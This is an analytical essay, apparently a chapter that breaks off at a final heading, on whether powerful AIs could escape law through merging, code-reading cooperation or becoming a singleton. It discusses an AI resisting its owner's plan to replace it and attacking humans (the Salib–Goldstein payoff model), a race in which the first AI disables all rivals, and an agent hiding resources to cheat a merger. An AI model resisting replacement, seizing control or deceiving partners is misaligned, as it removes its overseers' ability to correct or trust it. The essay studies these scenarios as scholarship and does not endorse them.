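Wei Dai expects powerful AI systems to avoid both war and law, roughly by merging with each other. Once two agents have merged, the loser of a random draw between them can't go back on the result. This is the best argument that agents could escape institutions in a multipolar world, where several agents are comparably powerful and none can overrule the rest.

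In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considers two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have to manage more employees with aims of their own. Two AI systems have the same choice, but merging has fewer drawbacks for them. They can build a third system with exactly the goals they agreed on, then give it all their information and property. They only need to check it once, while they are building it. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent in this way.

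Robin Hanson has argued that people should try to keep today's law in force so that future robots will respect human property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have "no reason to use laws" to keep the peace among themselves, so the effort would probably be futile. Merging would also help AIs compete. Dai thinks an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it might be at a serious disadvantage, because it could hardly merge with one that doesn't.

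### What the successor would want

A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. If agents A and B merge, their successor tries to maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, with weight *w* on A's and 1 − *w* on B's.

Suppose they have one unit of energy to divide, and each values its share by the square root, so the first bit matters more than the last. If A's share is *x*, the successor maximises *w*√*x* + (1 − *w*)√(1 − *x*). At the best division, moving a little energy from one side to the other leaves the total unchanged, which happens when

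*x* = *w*² / (*w*² + (1 − *w*)²).

| A's weight | A's share | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 0.97 | 0.24 |

A small change in the weight makes a large difference, so A and B will care a lot about it. Suppose they stayed apart and used a fifth of the energy guarding against each other, leaving each with 0.4. Both would then gain from any merger with a weight between about 0.45 and 0.55, but they would still have to bargain over which weight in that range to choose.

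They would also have to agree on units for their utility functions. Doubling all the numbers in A's function doesn't change what A wants, but a successor that weighted the two functions equally would now give A 80 percent of the energy. If both agents valued energy in proportion to the amount, any weight above 0.5 on A's function would give A everything, and at exactly 0.5 the successor would be indifferent to how the energy was divided. They would then have to write the division into the agreement or draw lots for the weight.

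### Programs that read each other

Agents might also manage without courts while staying separate, if each could read how the other makes decisions. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The first player's payoff comes first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

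Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets each player submit a program that can read the other's program before choosing. Suppose both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". The programs match, so each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

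Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if two programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, adding a comment to one would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that doesn't require identical code. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

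Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for proof that the other will go first. They escape through a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Applied to one round of the game, the argument goes as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same is true the other way round.
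2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
3. Step 2 follows from reading the two programs, so the system can prove it. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and each player gets 2.

Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation, because none exists in a sound system. It defects and gets 1, so nobody can exploit it. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

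Real programs can't search forever, but the result still holds if they can search long enough proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that such programs can be hard to predict. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect sounds friendlier than FairBot, but two of these defect against each other, because the same argument now proves that they will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since produced computer-checked proofs of results like these.

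Programs can also run each other instead of looking for proofs, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If each program always ran the other, they would never stop. They do stop if each one cooperates outright with a 1 in 20 chance, and otherwise runs the other and copies its choice. The chain of simulations then ends after twenty steps on average, and every program in it cooperates.

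Readable programs would solve the commitment problems that Fearon described. A rising state that showed its rival such a program could credibly promise to pay $50 next year. But the programs don't determine how much it should pay. Tennenholtz proved that they can support any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others combined against it. Barasz and colleagues likewise find it easier to imagine two agents cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma than three agreeing on how to divide a prize.

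### Is the code on show the code that runs?

All of this assumes that an agent runs the code it shows. Barasz and colleagues themselves call a perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. In a 2023 forum debate, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, the questioner compared AIs reading each other's code to people looking at each other's MRI scans. A modern AI system consists largely of learned numbers, and having them is very different from knowing what the system will do. It may also have no explicit utility function to combine with another's. Running a copy in a closed test environment might help, but AIs would find it hard to contain another AI for the same reasons people do.

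Some participants answered that sufficiently intelligent agents would see what they could gain and find a way around these obstacles. Dai argued more specifically that self-improving AIs will probably end up with stable, explicit values, because such values are harder for others to manipulate and make coordination easier. Dai added that even AIs without such values could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise.

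The MRI comparison is a good objection to program equilibrium, which requires each agent to understand a rival that may be trying to mislead it. It is a weaker objection to merging, because the parties can choose a design for their successor that both find easy to check. But they would need to know how to build a very capable mind with exactly the aims they specified, which people can't yet do. Each would also have to describe its own aims accurately. This is easier if the aims are simple, and Dai expects an AI that only wants paperclips to have an advantage. An agent with aims as complicated as a human's might have to simplify them or decline to merge.

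*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) calls formal proofs about a hostile opponent's code "hopeless in practice". In a 2013 tournament between programs that could read one another's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass instead wrote nine strategies in plain English. For each pair, a language model read both strategies and applied the first to decide whether to split a prize equally or take all of it. The strategy that scored best shared with exactly those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always took everything came last.

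Cooperation was unusually easy in this game, because a player gained about five times as much when another player shared with it as it lost by sharing itself. More importantly, players couldn't lie about their strategies, because the model applied whatever strategy each one showed. The tournament suggests that agents can do well by judging each other's intentions without a formal proof, but it doesn't show that they could detect a faked strategy.

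Agents can merge without being certain that it will work, but they need more confidence than they would for a single round of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who refuses to trust anyone gets 1. Cooperating with an apparent FairBot brings 2 if the FairBot is genuine and 0 if it is a fake, so cooperating is worthwhile as long as the chance of a fake is below half. The agents who would each keep 0.4 of the energy by staying apart would each get 0.5 by merging, and these shares are worth 0.63 and 0.71 to them. If a faulty successor would leave an agent with nothing, the agent should merge only if the chance of a faulty successor is below about 11 percent.

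Even a perfect successor can't share out property it doesn't know about. Suppose two agents each own 50 units of energy and agree on equal weights. One hands over 40 and hides 10 with a secret copy of itself. The successor splits the 90 units it has, so the cheat's side ends up with 55 and the other with 45. If the successor later found the hidden energy, it would count it as part of the cheat's half. The cheat would therefore lose nothing by hiding energy unless the agreement included a penalty, and a rule with a penalty is much like the law that merging was meant to make unnecessary.

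### Different views of the future

Fixed weights also work badly if the parties expect different things to happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

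With equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each party. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each is 90 percent sure of getting the whole cake, which is worth 30, so each expects 27. No fixed weights would give both of them this much. Critch and Russell prove that the robot must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot observes, or else one party could do better without the other doing worse. If the cake is red, equal weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and she gets all of it.

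This result undermines Dai's 2008 proposal, under which the successor averages the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities. After averaging, the two colours are equally likely, so the robot splits the cake in half and each party's expected utility is 7 lower than it could have been.

Shifting the weights amounts to a bet. After two observations like this, Alice's weight would be 81 times Bob's. If they had only signed a contract, Bob might try to get out of it, and Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to honour them afterwards. After a complete merger, Bob would no longer exist as a separate agent who could object. So an agent that knew it might be wrong about the future could reasonably hesitate to merge on these terms.

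### Racing to commit

The ability to make binding commitments can also make bargaining worse. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to visibly throw away the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve to avoid a crash. Agents that care only about consequences therefore have a reason to commit early, before they have learned much about each other. If both do, the result may be the equivalent of a crash.

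In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. These commitments, made before the AIs meet, lock them into war.

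The difference can be small. Suppose A values its share of a unit of energy in proportion to its size, B values its share in proportion to the square root of its size, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives A 67 percent and B 33 percent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 62 percent and B 38 percent. If A has committed to the first and B to the second, they demand a total of 105 percent. This can happen even if both calculate perfectly, because each committed before it knew which rule the other would use.

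Superintelligent agents might not wait even if they saw this coming. Kokotajlo argues that they would all gain from learning more first, but each gains by committing before the others. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from 2025, proposes milder punishments. Each agent destroys whatever its rival takes beyond what the agent's own demand leaves over, plus half a point for every point by which the agent falls short of that demand. If both demand 51 percent, each ends up with 47, but if both demand 60, each ends up with only 20. Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might still do well to give in to a rival that had committed without knowing that the agent would give in, so there could still be a reason to commit first.

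Even agents that can make binding joint commitments may not find a deal they both prefer. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study a game of Chicken in which a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5. If both players expect to get the 5, neither will agree to toss a coin for that role, because the toss would give each only 3 on average. They may also claim to expect the 5 even if they don't.

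Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose keeping the contest but making every outcome better. Each player writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they commit in advance to carrying out a milder version of the result.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
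| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In this version of the game, the second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never choose this on its own, but under the agreement it can concede and the first player can pay it 3, which produces the 5 and 3 in the second row. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Both should accept the agreement whatever they expect to happen. They might still both dare, but they would lose much less if they did.

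Agents could also make a deal before anyone knows who is stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which the United States and China agree to share resources before either knows which would otherwise dominate. If each side's utility were the square root of its share, an even chance of everything or nothing would be worth 0.5 and a guaranteed half would be worth about 0.71, so both would prefer to share. But once one side had won, it could raise its utility to 1 by keeping everything, so the agreement would have to bind it. The scenario relies partly on AI that lets the parties bind themselves and partly on third parties that enforce the deal. Those third parties would have to be strong enough to resist the winner, which would be difficult if the winner dominated the world.

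### Is a merger an institution?

When a merger is complete, only one agent remains. It weighs A's aims against B's much as a person weighs an early night against a late film, without needing anyone else's agreement. On this reading, the successor has no institutions because it is alone. This doesn't make A and B immune to institutions, since they no longer exist as separate agents.

The merger can also be seen as an institution. A and B wanted to protect their interests from each other, and the agreed weights, or the agreed rule for shifting them, do this permanently. A federal constitution does something similar for a country's regions, but it needs courts and police. The successor needs neither, because it doesn't want to break the rule. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that people sometimes use the word "institution" for a way of making conditional commitments binding. Critch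 and colleagues go further and model institutions as programs. In this sense, a merger would be an extremely strict institution that its founders could never leave or repeal.

The first reading seems better for a successor that really is one mind, since nobody is left whose behaviour the weights could guide. But the agents need institutions in order to merge. They have to share an understanding of what happens if talks fail, what counts as proof that the successor is sound, and who hands over their property first. More intelligent agents might settle these questions very quickly, but they would still have to settle them.

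The second reading fits better if the agents combine their aims but remain separate. Dai suggested this for minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share one utility function. They would have no conflicts of interest, but they would still need conventions, as drivers do even when they only want to avoid a crash. They might also need a trusted third party to check that everyone had made the change. Dai saw that the process could stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

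## Would a single dominant mind be free of institutions?

If all powerful agents merged, the one remaining mind would have no equals to deal with. A superintelligence might also reach this position by getting so far ahead that it could stop anyone else from catching up. Either way, it seems to have escaped institutions by being alone.

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. The decision-maker need not be a single mind. A world democracy or a dictatorship could qualify, and so could a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, because once enough agents followed it, the rest would do better by joining.

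Most of these orders would have many institutions. A world democracy would need elections and courts, and a universal moral code would itself be an institution, since it would last only while agents expected one another to follow it. Only a singleton consisting of one mind could have no institutions at the top, and it might still rule over billions of agents who had many.

### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could stop the race

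The main argument for a singleton is that it could end competition. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how a civilisation could lose everything it values while growing richer and more capable. Bostrom imagines people who have become software and hire specialised programs to do more and more of their thinking. They begin with arithmetic, then pay for help putting their thoughts into words, and finally let a program make their personal decisions. Anyone who still does these things unaided gradually loses ground to more efficient rivals. Eventually there may be great wealth and advanced technology but no conscious being to enjoy them. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do nothing but dull work.

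A society could try to prevent such competitors from arising. Checking every copy of a mind against the original would catch copying errors, but minds also change as they grow, learn and combine in new ways, so the society might have to ban nearly all experimentation. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure to multiply. Bostrom therefore prefers to change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of thought and subsidising minds that can still enjoy life.

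If only one country did this, its economy would grow more slowly than its neighbours', and selection would continue between countries. Its government might foresee this and drop the policy before losing anything. A singleton has no neighbours, so it could keep the tax forever.

People might instead protect what they value by spending their own money on it. Bostrom doubts this would be enough, because more efficient rivals might rob them or claim all the unowned resources in space first. People who want the far future to contain enjoyable lives may also contribute too little, because each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference. Shulman's patient colonists would avoid some of these problems, but they would still have to defend what they held.

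Bostrom also considers a long struggle between shifting alliances. If agents could bind themselves to an alliance permanently, some of those who value enjoyment might end up on the winning side and be safe for good. He counts the winning alliance as a kind of singleton. This broad definition makes the claim that only a singleton could control evolution easier to defend but less informative. Any agreement that reliably stopped the race would count as a singleton, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one ruling mind to a treaty with strong enough enforcement.

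### The gardener

Scott Alexander wants one ruling mind, a superintelligence that shares human values. He compares it to a gardener who tends the whole universe and removes whatever threatens the things people care about. Such a ruler has already won every competition, so it never has to sacrifice art or kindness to compete. Alexander acknowledges that a ruler able to coordinate everything might turn out like Stalin, but he seems willing to take the risk.

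In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith examines the wish for control behind this idea, using "yang" to mean the urge to act on the world and master it. Failed attempts to plan economies, design perfect cities and fix their partners have taught people to be wary of this urge. Transhumanists can reply that the planners failed because they were ignorant and weak, and that a superintelligence would be neither. But Carlsmith also points to traditions of individual rights and checks on power. These exist partly because people disagree about what is good, and a better-informed ruler would still have to decide whose values to follow.

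Many people fear an AI that would seize the universe to fill it with paperclips. Carlsmith points out that if they would seize it themselves to fill it with happy lives, they can object to the AI's goal but hardly to its ambition. In another essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a kind and law-abiding sect whose members spend their own money on paperclips and store them in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone even if the space could be put to better use, whereas a gardener who wanted the best possible use of all matter would remove the paperclips.

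This is a strong objection to a ruler that imposes one pattern everywhere, but a weaker one to a ruler that only prevents murder and the worst weapons. Carlsmith himself would ban people from making bioweapons in their basements, and he grants in his summary of the essays that tolerance may not be enough to secure a good future. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be so unobtrusive that its subjects would hardly notice it from day to day. But even an unobtrusive ruler has to decide what counts as a threat, and nobody could overrule it.

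### Is the ruler free?

Human rulers depend on their subjects. Farmers who expect a king to seize the whole harvest will plant very little, so he does better by keeping to a tax they can predict. This gives him a reason to respect a rule that nobody can enforce against him. A superintelligence with machines for every task would not need the farmers, so it would keep its promises to them only if it wanted to.

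The ruler might have more trouble with its own parts. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres halfway round the Earth. If the ruler thinks a million times faster than a human, that delay would feel like about 18.5 hours, and a question and its answer would seem to take about a day and a half. Longer distances would mean longer delays.

| Distance between two parts | Time light takes | How long it feels |
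|---|---|---|
| 30 metres, across a large building | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.067 seconds | 18 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 42 years |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

More intelligence can't shorten these delays, and faster thought makes them feel longer. A mind that fitted into one building could consider everything together, but a single explosion might destroy it. If it spread over several planets, it would be much safer, but its parts on Mars would often have to act without consulting the rest. It could make the delays feel shorter by thinking more slowly. At a thousand times human speed, a message halfway round the Earth would seem to take only about a minute, and a singleton has no rivals to make it hurry. It could make its major decisions slowly and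 as a whole, while leaving fires and power failures to whichever part was nearest.

The mind would probably delegate by running many copies of itself, and even copies with exactly the same aims need rules. Suppose two jobs need doing and two copies must each choose one. If they reason identically from the same information, they choose the same job. If each tosses a coin, they still clash half the time. A rule that the copy with the lower serial number takes the job farther north solves the problem. It works like the rule that whoever arrives first uses the land, except that neither copy cares which job it gets.

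*AGIs as collectives* argues that AIs working together will need structures and norms for sharing information, and that part of the group's thinking will happen through these structures. A well-organised debate, for example, makes it easier to judge the claims on each side. A group of AIs could reorganise itself more easily than a single mind could redesign its own parts, which fit together more tightly. But the members might have different goals, and competition between them could lead the group to behave dangerously.

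A commenter on the essay doubts that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, but offers two ways to tell them apart. One is to imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers and ask whether both would keep pursuing goals. The other is to look for a part that makes random choices so that another part can't predict it.

Copies of a mind on Earth and Mars would keep working if the link between them failed, so it makes sense to call them separate agents and their lasting rules institutions. These might be very simple, with schedules and job titles but no courts or money. The parts of a mind in one building might be useless when separated, much like the parts of a brain, and the rules that connect them are better described as the mind's structure. Once parts start to hide their plans from one another, they have a conflict of interest and would need something like inspections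 and penalties, whether they were in one building or on different planets.

### Keeping the parts loyal

Copies could come to disagree by learning different things. In a note on how a singleton might hold distant colonies together, Bostrom proposes building every colonist with a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that the colonist's descendants must have the same desire. The checks on new colonists would improve with technology, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

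The chance that a new colony defects would have to approach zero quickly. Suppose each colony founds one other, and each new colony has a 1 percent chance of defecting. After 100 generations, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has defected. If better checks halve the chance with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. But if each colony founds two others, the number of new colonies doubles each generation, which cancels the improvement, and the singleton can expect about one defection in 100 generations. The chance of defection therefore has to fall faster than the number of new colonies grows.

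Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI roughly as capable as humans would make it possible to preserve detailed values without losing any information, and to build an institution that faithfully pursued them. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

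Preserving the information is the easiest part. Suppose each stored copy of a yes-or-no fact has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the institution restores all the copies to the majority version every year. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years, and with nine, about once in 80 million years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far enough apart that one earthquake could not damage them all.

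The institution could preserve whole minds in the same way. It could restart a stored mind and ask what it thinks of a new technology, which nobody can do with the people who wrote the Bible. The harder problem is that a mind that works perfectly can still change its values when it learns something new. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's values are too, any experience might shift them.

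*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several precautions. For an important decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind, give them the facts in different orders and let them compare their conclusions. It could return ordinary workers to a tested state as often as possible. Researchers couldn't be reset so often because they need to remember what they have learned, so copies that had thought much less about the subject could supervise them and approve each new design. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that this treatment might be a moral catastrophe if some of these minds could suffer.

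These precautions look a lot like courts, inspections and votes. A mind that wanted all its copies to keep the same values for a million years might have to govern them more strictly than any state has governed people. Its parts would then always live under institutions, even if nothing ruled the mind as a whole.

The precautions work best against random changes. If one copy in a hundred drifts, the other ninety-nine can outvote it. But since the copies think alike, an argument that changes one copy's mind might change them all, and voting would then not prevent the change. The institution could avoid such arguments, or stop studying philosophy altogether. It could even halt technological progress, but then it might never leave the Earth, where complex life will probably die out within two billion years.

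### Harder to escape than before

Institutions have often ended because the people in them died, changed sides or lost a war. Hitler's Reich was meant to last a thousand years but was defeated after 12. Other governments fell when their own soldiers refused to defend them. A world government that relied on loyal AI would have no foreign enemies, unless it met aliens, and its AI officials would not age or rebel. It could watch for the slow changes that Greif and Laitin think undermine institutions, and correct them before they became dangerous.

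Finnveden and his co-authors also ask whether discontented people could overthrow such a government. They estimate that renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall a great deal. A rich institution could therefore afford to assign an AI to watch each person. It might need to do much less, such as preventing anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

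So advanced AI could make institutions harder to escape, even for the people who founded them. Such institutions need not be tyrannical. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution could be stable against all changes except those made by an approved route, such as a vote. A democracy might use the same methods to make sure nobody ever abolished elections.

The argument is about what is feasible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that a dominant institution could store values and defend itself, but less confident that it could keep its AI systems faithful. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. They are much more confident that one could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, where it could just stop changing.

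### One superintelligence or several?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely it is that a single superintelligence will end up in control. They model a race in which the first AI prepares to disable all others, while the second prepares to defend itself. Let *A* be the time needed for the attack, *D* the time needed for the defence, and *L* the second AI's lag behind the first. The first AI wins outright if

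*A* < *L* + *D*.

The examples below give the times in days.

| Lag (*L*) | Attack (*A*) | Defence (*D*) | *L* + *D* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | One AI remains |
| 25 | 30 | 10 | 35 | One AI remains |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 15 | Both remain |

In the second case, the defender works three times as fast as the attacker but still loses because it started too late. The time an AI needs to become capable of attacking makes no difference, because the model assumes it is the same for both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate the odds for someone who expects the lag to last months but attacks and defences to take days. With their illustrative probabilities, the chance that only one AI remains is at least 92 percent.

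Nobody knows the real values of these quantities. The model also assumes that the first AI attacks as soon as it can and that no deal can prevent this. Fearon showed that two sides can usually find a deal that both prefer to war, though they may be unable to trust each other to keep it. The two AIs could also form a singleton without a fight by agreeing to merge.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, nation states and international organisations. This is weak evidence, because political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, largely because empires dissolved. Bostrom also thinks surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to establish, while encryption might make it harder.

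Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. A single superintelligence would then have a 90 percent chance of not sharing them, but among a hundred, about ten would share them and could form alliances to protect us. This reasoning depends on the AIs being different from one another. If developers trained all hundred in the same way, they might all have the same flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humans could also die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

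For everyone except the ruler, an order run by one mind would be an institution they could not leave. People in a badly governed country can sometimes emigrate, and they can see that others live better elsewhere. A rival state may also overtake their government or invade. Bostrom warns that none of this would help the subjects of a bad singleton, and suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger. A singleton's subjects might still trade, marry and own land much as people do now. But they would keep their land only as long as the ruler allowed it, and no court could make the ruler give it back.

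## Would human law and property hold superintelligent agents?

Human landowners might be safer among many superintelligent agents than under a single ruler, because agents who need law and property to deal with one another might apply the same rules to people. But the agents' institutions would have to protect people as well as the agents themselves. For example, two superintelligences could keep every agreement with each other and still divide everyone else's land between them.

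### Retiring among stronger neighbours

In 2009 Robin Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted weak, stupid robots that were easy to kill. Hanson compared this to choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant looks for work, good things to buy and few thieves, and hardly anyone would pick a country because its people were short and sickly.

He argued that once robots are vastly more capable than people, humanity will be more like someone choosing where to retire. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with us, they needn't share our values. Suppose people own 1 percent of an economy that grows 10,000-fold. The robots could take that share, but if they didn't, it would be worth 100 times the whole original economy, and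 nobody would need a job.

Hanson later suggested why superintelligent agents might honor contracts with humans. *Chalmers Reply #2*, his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, proposes strictly enforcing contracts for retirement and inheritance. Older generations would save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. Descendants who broke these contracts would risk weakening contract law in general, which they would need for their own business.

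This argument depends on AIs needing law among themselves, but Wei Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no use for it. Even if they did need law, they could write laws that protected only AIs. Hanson saw this danger and advised people to make the line between "them" and "us" less noticeable than other distinctions.

A commenter on Hanson's proposal suggested lawful ways that AIs could ruin retirees. Because oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove it from the air. They would supply oxygen for life to everyone then alive and charge newcomers the market price. A burst of inflation could meanwhile wipe out people's savings. Neither action would break a contract, so the retirees need some influence over the law as well as neighbours who obey it.

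Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied to Hanson that shared values would in principle be worth far more than shared law. She compared what people gain by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing them. But she agreed that law deserved more attention in practice, because outsiders can check conduct more easily than values. For example, an inspector can find out whether a company gives its workers toilet breaks, but it is almost impossible to tell whether its policy on breaks is the best one by everybody's values.

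Grace made an exception for an AI that took control of everything almost at once. Nobody could then enforce a rule against it, so its values would matter most. She thought this unlikely. She expected AI to improve in steps, and expected that for a long time no single agent would be stronger than the rest of society.

### Would rights prevent a war?

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein fear that existing law would push people and AIs into conflict well before anyone had complete control. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider an AI that is roughly as capable as people, has somewhat different goals from its owner's, and is legally property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. Since the police and the courts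 would side with the owner, it also has reason to treat everyone as an enemy.

Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other for good. The AI's payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack although both would do better in peace. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects the worst.

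Giving the AI a right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose people could still make the AI work for them, but the right moved 1,500 units from them to an AI that obeyed. The AI would get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would get 3,500. But if attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since they would give something up every day they kept it.

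Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should have the same rights as companies to make contracts, own property and sue. An agreement not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading a vaccine for computing time. In the model, each side earns 3 units from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001 units, more than it would from a successful attack, so both prefer to keep trading.

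The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein think that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but that is true only if the discount is small enough. If each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. For it to be worth more than 5,000, the drop must be below 0.06 percent. An agent that discounts the future by 5 percent a year would meet this condition if it traded every day, but not if it traded once a month.

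Trade also can't keep the peace if it has a known end. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would attack then, since a payoff of 5,000 is higher than one of 3. Expecting this, each would attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the first. A confident forecast that human work will be worthless in twenty years could therefore cause a war today.

Even if trade has no foreseeable end, each side has to believe that the other will choose it. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, trading is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side attacks is below about 83 percent. If trade is worth only 5,500, that chance has to be below 33 percent. Salib and Goldstein think law could help even if it changed no payoffs, because granting rights would signal that people meant to trade.

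They also cite evidence that trade and peace go together. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence, and in one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies were about equally capable, so the studies can't show what happens when one side is better at nearly everything the other does.

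Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with little loss to itself and had no use for human work. They write that humans would be "dead either way" with such a system. Rights might even help a weaker AI become that powerful by letting it buy chips and influence. To prevent this, they would deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves freely or to keep their affairs private, and would punish violations according to how much power the AI gained. People might also prepare to cripple advanced chip production if they were losing a war against AIs, which would harm AIs more than humans.

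Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, warns that giving AIs legal rights could backfire. Companies have used their legal standing to shape the law in their own favour, sometimes against the public interest, and AIs with the same rights might do this better. The duties in Salib and Goldstein's scheme would then last only as long as people could keep AIs from repealing them.

### A ruler too strong to punish

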